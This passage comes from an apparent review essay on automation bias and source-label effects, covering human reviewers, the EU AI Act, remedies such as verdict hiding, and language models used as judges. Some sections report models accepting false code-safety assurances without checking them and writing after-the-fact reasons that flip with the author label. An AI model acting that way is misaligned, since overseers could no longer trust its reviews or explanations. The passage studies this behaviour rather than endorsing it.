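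Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and found none. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other information called into question, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

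The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. But the two earlier experiments gave the same result, so the scandal can't fully explain it. The choice to compare the algorithm with a human expert matters more, because people who follow bad predictions from both equally often would show no automation bias in this design. A comparison with people who received no prediction could still show a large effect.

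Sánchez reports a medical experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some over-reliance on machines may therefore be over-reliance on advice in general. Even so, a hospital that installs an AI tool adds another source of advice that physicians may over-rely on.

### Signs of copying in hospital notes

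Few studies can observe reliance on AI in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Chinese hospitals with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

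Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists' own notes revealed which patients had used the chatbot. A statistical classifier did little better than chance, and separate comparisons of histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments found no significant differences. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that specialists had not simply adopted the AI's content.

There is good evidence that the specialists did not paste the report's text into their notes, but the trial was designed to prevent this. They read the report on the patient's phone, from which they could not copy it, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. A hospital that put the same report in an editable window beside the notes might get a different result.

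The trial also does not show how specialists treat wrong advice. Many notes lacked an entry for the diagnosis or another item, but where a comparison was possible, the report and the specialist agreed more than nine times out of ten. A specialist who adopted the report's correct diagnosis without saying so would usually have written the same note as one who worked it out independently. The researchers would have needed a good number of wrong reports to tell the two apart.

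Even real independence from the report was not clearly good for patients. Expert raters, who did not know who had written each one, gave the chatbot's diagnostic sections an average of 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' notes 2.49. The ratings excluded cases in which the two disagreed and included notes left blank, so the scores reflect how thoroughly busy doctors document their work more than who makes better diagnoses.

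### Code review and the revert rate

Programmers usually review one another's changes before adding them to a shared program, and AI systems can now produce large numbers of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of an enterprise "2x mandate", describes the resulting bottleneck in its title. None of the experiments above involved programmers, so it is uncertain how far their error rates apply to code. Programmers can run tests, a kind of independent check that radiologists lack.

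A company can easily count its *reverts*, which are changes that someone later undoes. If the share of changes reverted stays flat while AI writes more of the code, managers may conclude that review is as good as ever. But a defect leads to a revert only if it gets past the reviewer, someone later notices it, and they undo the change instead of patching it. If *e* is the share of changes submitted with a serious defect, *d* the share of those that review catches, and *s* the share of the rest that someone later reverts, then

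revert rate = *e*(1 − *d*)*s*.

Changes in the other two quantities can hide a decline in review quality. The numbers below are invented.

| | Defective when submitted | Caught in review | Accepted with a defect | Share of these reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Review gets worse, and fewer defects lead to reverts | 10% | 60% | 4% | 25% | 1% |
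| Review gets worse, but the code gets better | 5% | 60% | 2% | 50% | 1% |

In the second row, the share of changes that go in with a defect is twice as large, so if the company also doubles its output, it accumulates four times as many defects. The value of *s* might fall because overworked programmers have less time to trace problems to their source, or because later code may depend on the faulty change, which makes patching it easier than undoing it. Recent defects may also not have been found yet.

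The third row is less alarming because the share of defective changes is the same as before. But the company now depends more on the AI and less on its reviewers, and would find this out only if the AI got worse. The company can't judge how well review works from a flat or rising revert rate unless it also knows how many defects reviewers had the chance to catch.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Alberdi's readers and the Spanish doctors were compared with people who saw no advice, the Dutch civil servants with people who saw human advice, and Dratsch's radiologists with their own performance when the advice was right. The same group of reviewers could show a large effect in one comparison and none in another.

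The advice was wrong in 30 per cent of the main set in Dratsch's experiment, half of the cases in the flawed arm of Qazi's, and 57 per cent of the tables that Beck and colleagues scored. As in Skitka's experiment, error rates this high exaggerate the total harm that a better aid would do, but they may understate how readily people would follow each of its errors. Multiplying an experiment's over-reliance rate by a real system's error rate therefore gives only a rough forecast.

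The effort of checking depends on what the machine produces. Sánchez suggests that AI helped in screening because it pointed to a spot that readers could inspect quickly, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between MASAI and Goh's trial, and the cost-of-checking rule predicts it. It does not cover the cancers that CAD left unmarked, because a missing mark gives the reader nothing to inspect.

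The same advice can help one reviewer and harm another. The British CAD trial found an average effect of zero, but when Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed it, they found that the program had reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them elsewhere, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. The average was therefore a poor guide to the program's effect on any particular reader. A reader who would catch only 20 per cent of some kind of cancer alone can lose at most 20 percentage points through bad advice and gain up to 80 through good advice, while one who would catch 90 per cent can lose up to 90 points and gain at most 10.

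## Changing the review: accountability, training and judging before seeing the machine's answer

A remedy for automation bias has to address the step where the review goes wrong. An order to open the readings would not have helped the AutoCAMS students who opened every one and still missed the conflict, and making the source clearer does not help an annotator who never looks at it. Most of the remedies researchers have tested try to make people check, and few do much to help people who check and still miss the error.

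### Accountability

Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to justify their actions to someone. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on 181 students who did the simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for responding quickly or for keeping the circle centred did not reduce these errors.

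People therefore seem to put their effort where someone will judge it, and accountability doesn't make them more careful in general. But telling people what they are accountable for also gives them a specific goal, which can raise effort even if nobody will ask for a justification. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to give students the same goal without making them answerable to anyone. The negative finding may matter more to an employer, because a reviewer whose manager counts the cases cleared each day is accountable for speed.

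Mosier, Skitka and Heers had less success with the pilots who later shut down an engine after a false fire message. Imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it could run in either direction, because checking everything may make a pilot feel more accountable. Pilots also answer to an airline and a regulator every day, so the experiment may have added little accountability.

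*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students with a 60 per cent reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80 per cent reliable aid, but accountability eliminated the difference. An aid that is wrong 40 per cent of the time is probably worse than none, so the accountable students may have done better by ignoring it, which would not help someone whose aid is nearly always right.

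### A second person and a prompt to verify

Skitka's experiment with 144 students tested an obvious precaution, adding another reviewer. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid.

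Neither the partner nor the prompt significantly changed the number of errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that pairs and solo students were equally likely to miss unflagged events and to follow wrong directives. On average, the crews missed 31 per cent of the unflagged events. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31).

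The partners were far from independent. They looked at the same screen, read the same messages, and could each assume the other was watching the gauges. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a second reviewer who works separately and sees neither the machine's answer nor the first reviewer's decision.

The prompt had a different weakness. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so students could not use it to tell which ones needed checking.

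### Teaching people about automation bias

Skitka also varied the instructions. A third of the crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another third that they had to. The rest received the same order along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

| Instructions | Average commission errors, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
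|---|---|---|
| Can check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The explanation made no significant difference to omission errors, possibly because these errors stem from inattention. A student who has heard about commission errors knows to apply the lesson when a directive appears on the screen. An unflagged event comes with no such prompt, so the student can catch it only by scanning the gauges and the map throughout the flight.

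The evidence for the training is weaker than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reported an *F* value of 12.80 for the effect of instructions, where chance alone would produce a value near 1. With about 32 crews in each group, the averages and standard deviations in the table give an *F* value of only about 3.8. That is still statistically significant, and the difference between the top and bottom rows is fairly well supported, at 1.25 errors with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1.

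Skitka also reported that the explanation worked significantly better than the order to check, but on these figures the difference of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance. So could the difference of 0.53 between the order to check and the usual instructions. The interval for this second difference runs from about 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer, so the results don't rule out an effect from ordering people to check.

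Even the best-instructed crews followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. In the 2001 study of professional airline crews, Mosier and her colleagues found no effect of either the training or the prompt to verify. One short lesson is probably too little to offset years of flying with reliable equipment, although the study did not test that explanation.

### The awareness requirement in European law

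Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee them "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. High-risk systems include many used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

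An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Many systems may remain exempt after those dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A more general duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies.

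Skitka's explanation gave the students something close to awareness, but it did not change their omission errors. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret and override the output, and that the system come with suitable interface tools. But it does not require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers accept, and a company could more easily show that it had taught its staff about automation bias than that they had overcome it.

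*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing responsibility on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company that sells software for reading scans can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how long a doctor has for each scan.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because, as Skitka's pairs suggest, two officers at one screen, both looking at the face the computer picked, are not much better than one. Police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt from the rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

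### Experience of failure and planted errors

Letting people see a machine fail has more effect than telling them it can fail. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 AutoCAMS experiment, some of the 24 participants saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely. Only five of the 24 participants later accepted a wrong diagnosis, too few to show whether the training also prevented errors.

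Manzey and colleagues' larger experiment, in which one early failure kept students checking, supports the same conclusion. A single failure is easy to arrange during training, but it is unknown whether the effect lasts for months.

An employer can continue this training on the job by planting known errors among the real cases. Airport security agencies do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Reviewers then encounter errors more often, and the employer can measure how many of the planted ones they catch.

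*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) describes several failed attempts to make people search more carefully for rare targets. People did improve after brief sessions in which targets were common and feedback was immediate, and the improvement carried over to periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. An employer might therefore do better to plant errors in short, concentrated sessions than to spread them through the week.

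Suppose a reviewer receives 200 machine-written drafts a week, one of which contains a serious error, and the employer adds five drafts with planted errors. This raises the share of drafts with errors from 0.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. At five minutes each, the extra drafts take 25 minutes a week to check. After ten weeks, the employer has planted 50 errors. If the reviewer caught 40, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 67 to 89 per cent. There would be only about ten real errors in the same period, and the employer would not know about any that nobody had found.

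The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' online workers caught errors that looked like typing mistakes far more often than errors that broke the rules for counting emissions. An employer who planted swapped digits because they are easy to make would therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before the drafts go out, which creates a new risk that some will be left in.

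### Showing when the aid is unsure

Checking every output takes a lot of work, so it would help if reviewers knew which ones to check. A reviewer who knows only that an aid is right 98 per cent of the time has no reason to check one output rather than another.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids by presenting dynamic system confidence information*, tested a remedy with 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence level. The instructors with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

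For each case, a display of this kind gives reviewers a separate estimate of *p*, the probability of an error. They need this estimate to check only the difficult outputs, though the display doesn't make them more vigilant overall. If the aid's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the display will steer attention away from the wrong answers that most need a check, which are also the ones reviewers will be least likely to question.

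### Judging before the answer appears

Verdict hiding removes the answer that a reviewer might copy. It has five steps:

1. The reviewer judges the case from the evidence, with the machine's answer hidden.
2. The reviewer records that judgement, and the software locks it.
3. The software reveals the machine's answer.
4. The reviewer keeps the judgement or revises it, preferably with a reason.
5. The software logs the original judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision.

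It matters that reviewers record their judgement before they see the machine's answer. Alberdi and colleagues told readers to examine the breast X-rays before looking at the computer's marks, but readers could still leave a doubtful shadow undecided until they saw the marks. Locking the first judgement makes this harder, although a reviewer can still enter a careless first answer and then adopt the machine's.

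The log also helps distinguish real agreement from deference. If a reviewer and a machine both say "cancer", the final decision alone cannot show whether the reviewer reached it independently. An employer who has the reviewer's judgements from before and after seeing the machine's answer, and later learns the right answers, can count how often a change corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. Rosbach and colleagues counted both for their pathologists.

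A machine's answer can also be a list of candidates. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror and colleagues (2012) studied computer searches that return a list of fingerprints resembling one from a crime scene. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists, containing 55,200 comparisons, as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded the match or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the right print appeared further down.

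The order of the list showed examiners which prints the computer had rated most similar, so hiding that rating means shuffling the list as well as leaving out the similarity scores. The drawback is that when the computer's ranking is good, examiners have reason to start at the top, and shuffling makes them spend as much time on unlikely candidates as on likely ones. The false identifications are harder to excuse than starting at the top, because a print's position on the list does not affect how well it matches.

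Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured how forcing people to think affects over-reliance on AI. Their 199 participants chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some versions, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion with an explanation. The main result combines all three designs, so it is better evidence for making people pause than for making them decide first.

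Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chose an interface based on its reviewers' preferences would therefore tend to pick the one that let the most errors through. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy mental effort, who may have needed the help least.

### When people stick to their first answer

Reviewers can find it hard to give up a judgement they have recorded. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or entering their own provisional findings first. Those who entered their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They considered the AI less useful, but did not take longer.

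Verdict hiding can therefore exchange over-reliance for under-reliance. Consider only the cases in which the reviewer's first judgement differs from the machine's answer. Let *h* be the share of these in which the reviewer is right and *m* the share in which the machine is right. If committing first makes reviewers switch less often by *x* percentage points, regardless of who is right, then

change in accuracy = *x*(*h* − *m*).

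Suppose the machine is right in 70 per cent of disagreements and the reviewer in the other 30. If making reviewers record their own judgement first reduces switching to the machine's answer by 20 percentage points, whoever is right, accuracy on these cases falls by 8 points. If the reviewer were right in 70 per cent, it would rise by 8. Hiding the machine's answer until reviewers have judged is most useful when they have information the machine lacks, and it can do harm when the machine is more accurate than they are.

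A trial with a language model found no significant difference in accuracy between clinicians who saw the model's answer first and those who gave their own first. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases. Accuracy was 85 per cent when clinicians saw the model's answer first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent when they used conventional resources. The model alone scored 90 per cent. Because it made few errors to protect the clinicians from, the trial provides little evidence of how they would have treated a less accurate model.

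The method also suits some jobs better than others. A radiologist can record a finding before seeing the machine's, but someone reviewing a machine-written report would have to write the report themselves to form a complete judgement, so the machine would save no time. In a partial version, the reviewer would list the facts the report must contain and then open it. The employer could also hide the machine's answer at first in a random sample of cases. Reviewers would lose its initial help on only a few cases, and the employer would still learn how often they make the same mistakes as the machine without having seen its answer.

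### Language models as reviewers

Giving the review to a language model might seem to avoid the problem, because a model has no competing task and no end-of-day deadline. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested models that review computer code with help from a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. The models judged functions from real software, both with a security flaw and after the flaw was fixed.

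Liu and Gao gave the models either true notes about the code or false notes that the code contradicted. The false notes were either false assurances that a flawed function contained the safety check it lacked, or false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it contained. The table shows the results for one model, deepseek-chat.

| Functions and false note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes |
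|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired functions, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False alarms made this model more accurate, apparently because they directed it to the right line, where it found the check that the note had reported missing. They did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's eleven model configurations. Liu and Gao added seven models to see whether the pattern held, and false assurances significantly lowered the flaw detection rates of four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

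Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers but false assurances in only 28 per cent. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79 per cent of the claims in the false alarms and 76 per cent of those in the false assurances. This suggests that it had failed to dispute false assurances mostly because it had not checked the claims. False assurances may also have been harder to refute, because one line is enough to confirm that a check exists in the code, while confirming that it is missing means reading everything that might contain it. The model refuted every false claim on 48 of 57 repaired functions but on only 36 of the 57 flawed versions.

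The result resembles what happened to the readers of breast X-rays, who could take the absence of a mark as a reason to stop looking, but the cause may be different. Liu and Gao point out that developers train assistants to agree with their users, and a model might accept a reassuring note for that reason.

The remedies also had familiar results. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent on the original functions, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note did not help. Showing the notes only after a first judgement made true notes more useful in an exploratory test, but gave little protection against false assurances.

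A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked every claim, and a second call judged the function with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on new functions with false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. It also doubled the number of calls. Another model, qwen-plus, improved by 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

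The results for Qwen-plus also show the risk of relying on one test of a model reviewer. Compared with true notes, false assurances lowered the share of flaws it detected from 88 to 87 per cent on the first set of functions, and from 89 to 78 per cent on a later set.

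## How a source label changes the rating of the same work

Verdict hiding stops reviewers from copying a machine's answer, but it does not stop a source label from changing how they rate finished work.

### Isolating the label effect

To measure a label effect, a researcher keeps the work identical and changes only the source label:

label effect = mean rating under label A − mean rating under label B.

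The researcher has to assign the labels at random. If readers could choose, those who like machines might rate more of the work labeled as a machine's, and the result would partly reflect their existing preferences. Showing each reader a piece of work only once is also safer, because someone who saw the same work under two labels would guess the purpose of the experiment.

This comparison can't show whether people and machines produce work of different quality. To test that, the researcher has to vary the true source as well as the stated one. In the earlier hospital example, suppose doctors wrote half of the letters and a program wrote the rest, but the hospital states the wrong author half the time. The ratings below, out of 5, are invented.

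| True author | Patients told "doctor" | Patients told "program" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Program | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Doctor minus program | −0.3 | −0.3 | |

Within each row, the same letters score half a point higher when labelled "doctor". The program's letters score 0.3 points higher than the doctors' within each column, where the label is the same. An evaluation with truthful labels would produce only two of the four ratings, 4.2 for the doctors' letters and 4.0 for the program's. The hospital would conclude that its doctors write slightly better letters, even though patients prefer the program's letters when the label is the same.

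The table doesn't show whether the word "doctor" raises ratings or the word "program" lowers them. To find out, the hospital needs a third group of patients, who see no label. If they rated the program's letters 4.5, the whole effect would come from the word "program" lowering the score. Even these patients may guess the source, as readers of poems have done.

In real data the two rows may also show different label effects. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, point out that earlier research usually varied either the image or the label, so it couldn't show what happens when the two conflict. They showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with a correct label, a wrong label or none, and recorded their brain activity. A signal associated with re-evaluating what one sees was stronger with wrong labels than with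 no label. The AI faces were ones that earlier viewers had reliably judged to be artificial, so participants could probably see some of the conflicts. A label may have a different effect when the work visibly contradicts it than when readers have no reason to doubt it.

### One story in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, compared how source labels affect the judgments of people and language models. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the incident in the same 30 styles. The evaluators, 556 people and 13 other models, saw a description of a style and both versions, and chose the version that matched the style better. Each person made five choices.

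The researchers randomly divided the people into three groups. One saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw swapped labels, with GPT-4's passage under Queneau's name and his under GPT-4's. The models judged passages under the same three conditions. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them, each paired with Queneau's version. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's passage.

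| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second experiment | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages and the 13 models had no clear preference. With correct labels, the models chose the human passage 70 per cent of the time. A laboratory that had used only model judges and correct labels would have concluded that GPT-4 was far worse than Queneau at matching a style.

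The experiment can't separate the advantage of the human label from the disadvantage of the AI one, because it swaps both labels at once and each choice is between the two passages. But averaging the correct and swapped conditions cancels most of the label effect, giving about 55 per cent for people and 47 per cent for the 13 models. These are close to their unlabelled rates of 55 and 49 per cent.

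The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some of the effect could have come from a famous author's prestige. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The label effect was about as large both times. But only models took part in these repeats, so Queneau's name may still account for some of the effect on people, although 69 per cent of the human participants said they were not familiar with the book.

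Each of the 13 models showed a larger label effect than people did as a group. Haverals and Martin suggest the effect is larger because developers train models to defer to human preferences and because the word "AI" often appears near criticism in the text models learn from, but they did not test either explanation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

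### Reasons that change with the label

One of the 30 exercises had an objective standard because it was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". The human version never used the letter, while GPT-4's used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29 per cent of the time with correct labels and 64 per cent of the time when it was labelled as human. One model's evaluation praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter.

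Among people, the figure moved in the opposite direction, falling from 39 per cent (12 of 31) to 18 per cent (6 of 33). This might mean a clear rule protects people from the label effect, but with groups this small, chance could explain the difference.

The models also had to give reasons for their choices. From the second experiment, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages, first with correct labels and then with swapped ones. The models changed their choice in about a third of the pairs, and in 96 per cent of those they reversed at least one argument. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the passage was labelled human and called them excessive when it was labelled AI.

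The label affected some arguments more than others. When a model discussed clarity both times, it reversed its judgement of which passage was clearer in 9 per cent of pairs. When it discussed whether the passages followed a formal rule, it reversed its judgement in 30 per cent. This is surprising, because a reader can check a rule by counting letters or syllables, while clarity is partly a matter of taste. The models wrote their reasons after choosing, and may have cited a rule to defend a choice without checking whether the passages followed it. A company that asks a model judge to explain its scores therefore can't treat a sensible explanation as evidence that the label had no influence.

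### Sound and fallacious comments

Style is partly a matter of opinion, but the validity of an argument does not depend on who makes it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as generalising from too few cases.

People had written all the comments with AI assistance. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four statements about the source, or no statement. The table shows the average ratings.

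| Stated source | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |

Fallacious comments were rated 3.35 when labelled "human" and 2.53 when labelled "AI", a difference of 0.82 points. Compared with no label, the human label raised the rating by nearly a point, while the AI label made no significant difference. Without the unlabelled group, the gap would look like a penalty for AI. On the sound comments, none of the labels made a significant difference.

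The increase is puzzling because one might expect people to assume that a human wrote a comment unless told otherwise. Perhaps some readers who saw no label suspected AI, or being told explicitly that a human wrote the comments made them seem more trustworthy. The ratings alone can't separate these explanations.

Participants seem to have rated comments with mixed labels according to who they thought had supplied the ideas, and these ratings did not fall halfway between those for "human" and "AI". They tended to interpret "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that a person had refined.

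People seem to have used the label as a shortcut. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with about 28 for the others. In the literary experiment, people took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them. Less careful reading could explain the shorter times, and it would fit the finding that the two human-first labels made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, but the times alone do not prove it.

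Nahar and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found their ratings comparatively stable. No difference between two labels was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the stated source had a significant effect overall, and all three models gave both sound and fallacious comments lower average ratings under the AI label than under the human label, by 0.04 to 0.33 points. The labels therefore probably influenced the models, although the fallacious comments affected the models much less than they affected people.

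This is the opposite of the literary result, where the models were the more biased evaluators. The fallacy experiment used different models, and logic can be judged more objectively than style. The models also rated each comment separately, whereas the literary judges saw a human label and an AI label side by side, which made the contrast hard to miss. Researchers would have to vary these conditions one at a time to find out which matters.

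### Changing one's mind about an author

Readers often learn that AI was involved in a text only after they have formed an impression. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with 261 people in Japan, who read texts such as an apology letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. Participants rated the author, then did so again after being told that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text. AI had actually generated all of the texts, with minor corrections by a person.

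Readers generally rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after learning that AI had been used. Ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and some appreciated it.

Having the same people rate a text twice removes differences between groups of readers, but it also makes the purpose of the second rating obvious, so some people may have lowered their scores because they thought the researchers expected it. They also rated the author, not the text. One text was a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. Such a letter is supposed to show that its author cares, so a reader who thinks less of someone for leaving it to a machine hasn't necessarily misjudged the writing. The same reaction to a tutorial on new equipment would be harder to defend.

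### How people edit an abstract

People may say they think less of AI writing and still use it with few changes. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, recorded the edits that participants with relevant expertise made when preparing an abstract for an imaginary conference. Either researchers or an AI had written each abstract, and only some participants were told which. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing their source. Both groups had financial incentives to do the job well.

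Participants who did not know the source made more changes to the human abstracts than to the AI ones, which they found more readable. Those who knew the source made fewer changes to the human abstracts, so they edited both kinds a similar amount. Knowing the source only slightly affected how participants edited the AI abstracts. As in the fallacy experiment, the main change came from knowing that a human was the author.

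Hazra and colleagues conclude that perceptions of AI authorship, more than objective quality, drive much of the editing. Their design only partly supports this. The participants who did not know the source saw no label, so the difference in their editing must have come from the texts or from their own guesses. The labels were also always truthful, so the experiment can't show how people would edit an AI abstract they believed a human had written.

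The reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether a human or an AI had written the original abstract. This could mean that the extra changes to the human-written abstracts were unnecessary, or that those abstracts needed them to reach the same standard. The study could have distinguished between these explanations only if the reviewers had also judged the unedited versions.

### Taking advice and judging merit

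People favour the human label in most of these experiments, but they sometimes prefer machines as advisers. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants made estimates and forecasts, then revised them after receiving advice. They gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference, known as *algorithm appreciation*, weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

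In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite preference among people who had seen an algorithm perform. Participants chose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Algorithm aversion is this reluctance to use an algorithm that does better than the human alternative.

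Whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains the difference between these two papers better than the type of task does. Haverals and Martin say that people appreciate algorithms for objective forecasting and avoid them for subjective tasks, but the participants in Dietvorst's experiments were making forecasts too. People may expect a machine to be nearly perfect until they see it fail, and then give up on it faster than they would give up on a person.

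A source label should also matter more when people take advice than when they judge merit. Someone forecasting next year's sales can't look up the answer, so it makes sense to give more weight to a source that is usually right. A person judging the logic of a comment has the whole argument in front of them. The source might still be a useful clue if the argument is too hard to follow, but it can't make a fallacy valid. The players in Klingbeil's cooperation game, who followed bad advice more often when it had an AI label, were taking advice, while the readers of the news comments were judging merit.

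The direction of a label effect also depends on the alternative source that evaluators have in mind. An "AI" label may lower ratings if the alternative is a celebrated novelist but raise them if it is an anonymous stranger. The other items in the set can matter too. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered readers' trust only when they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

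### Why a fixed correction fails

An evaluator who knows the usual label effect might hope to add it to the machine's score. The fallacy experiment shows why this would go wrong. The label effect between "human" and "AI" was 0.82 points for fallacious comments and −0.04 for sound ones. If *f* is the share of comments that contain a fallacy, the average label effect is

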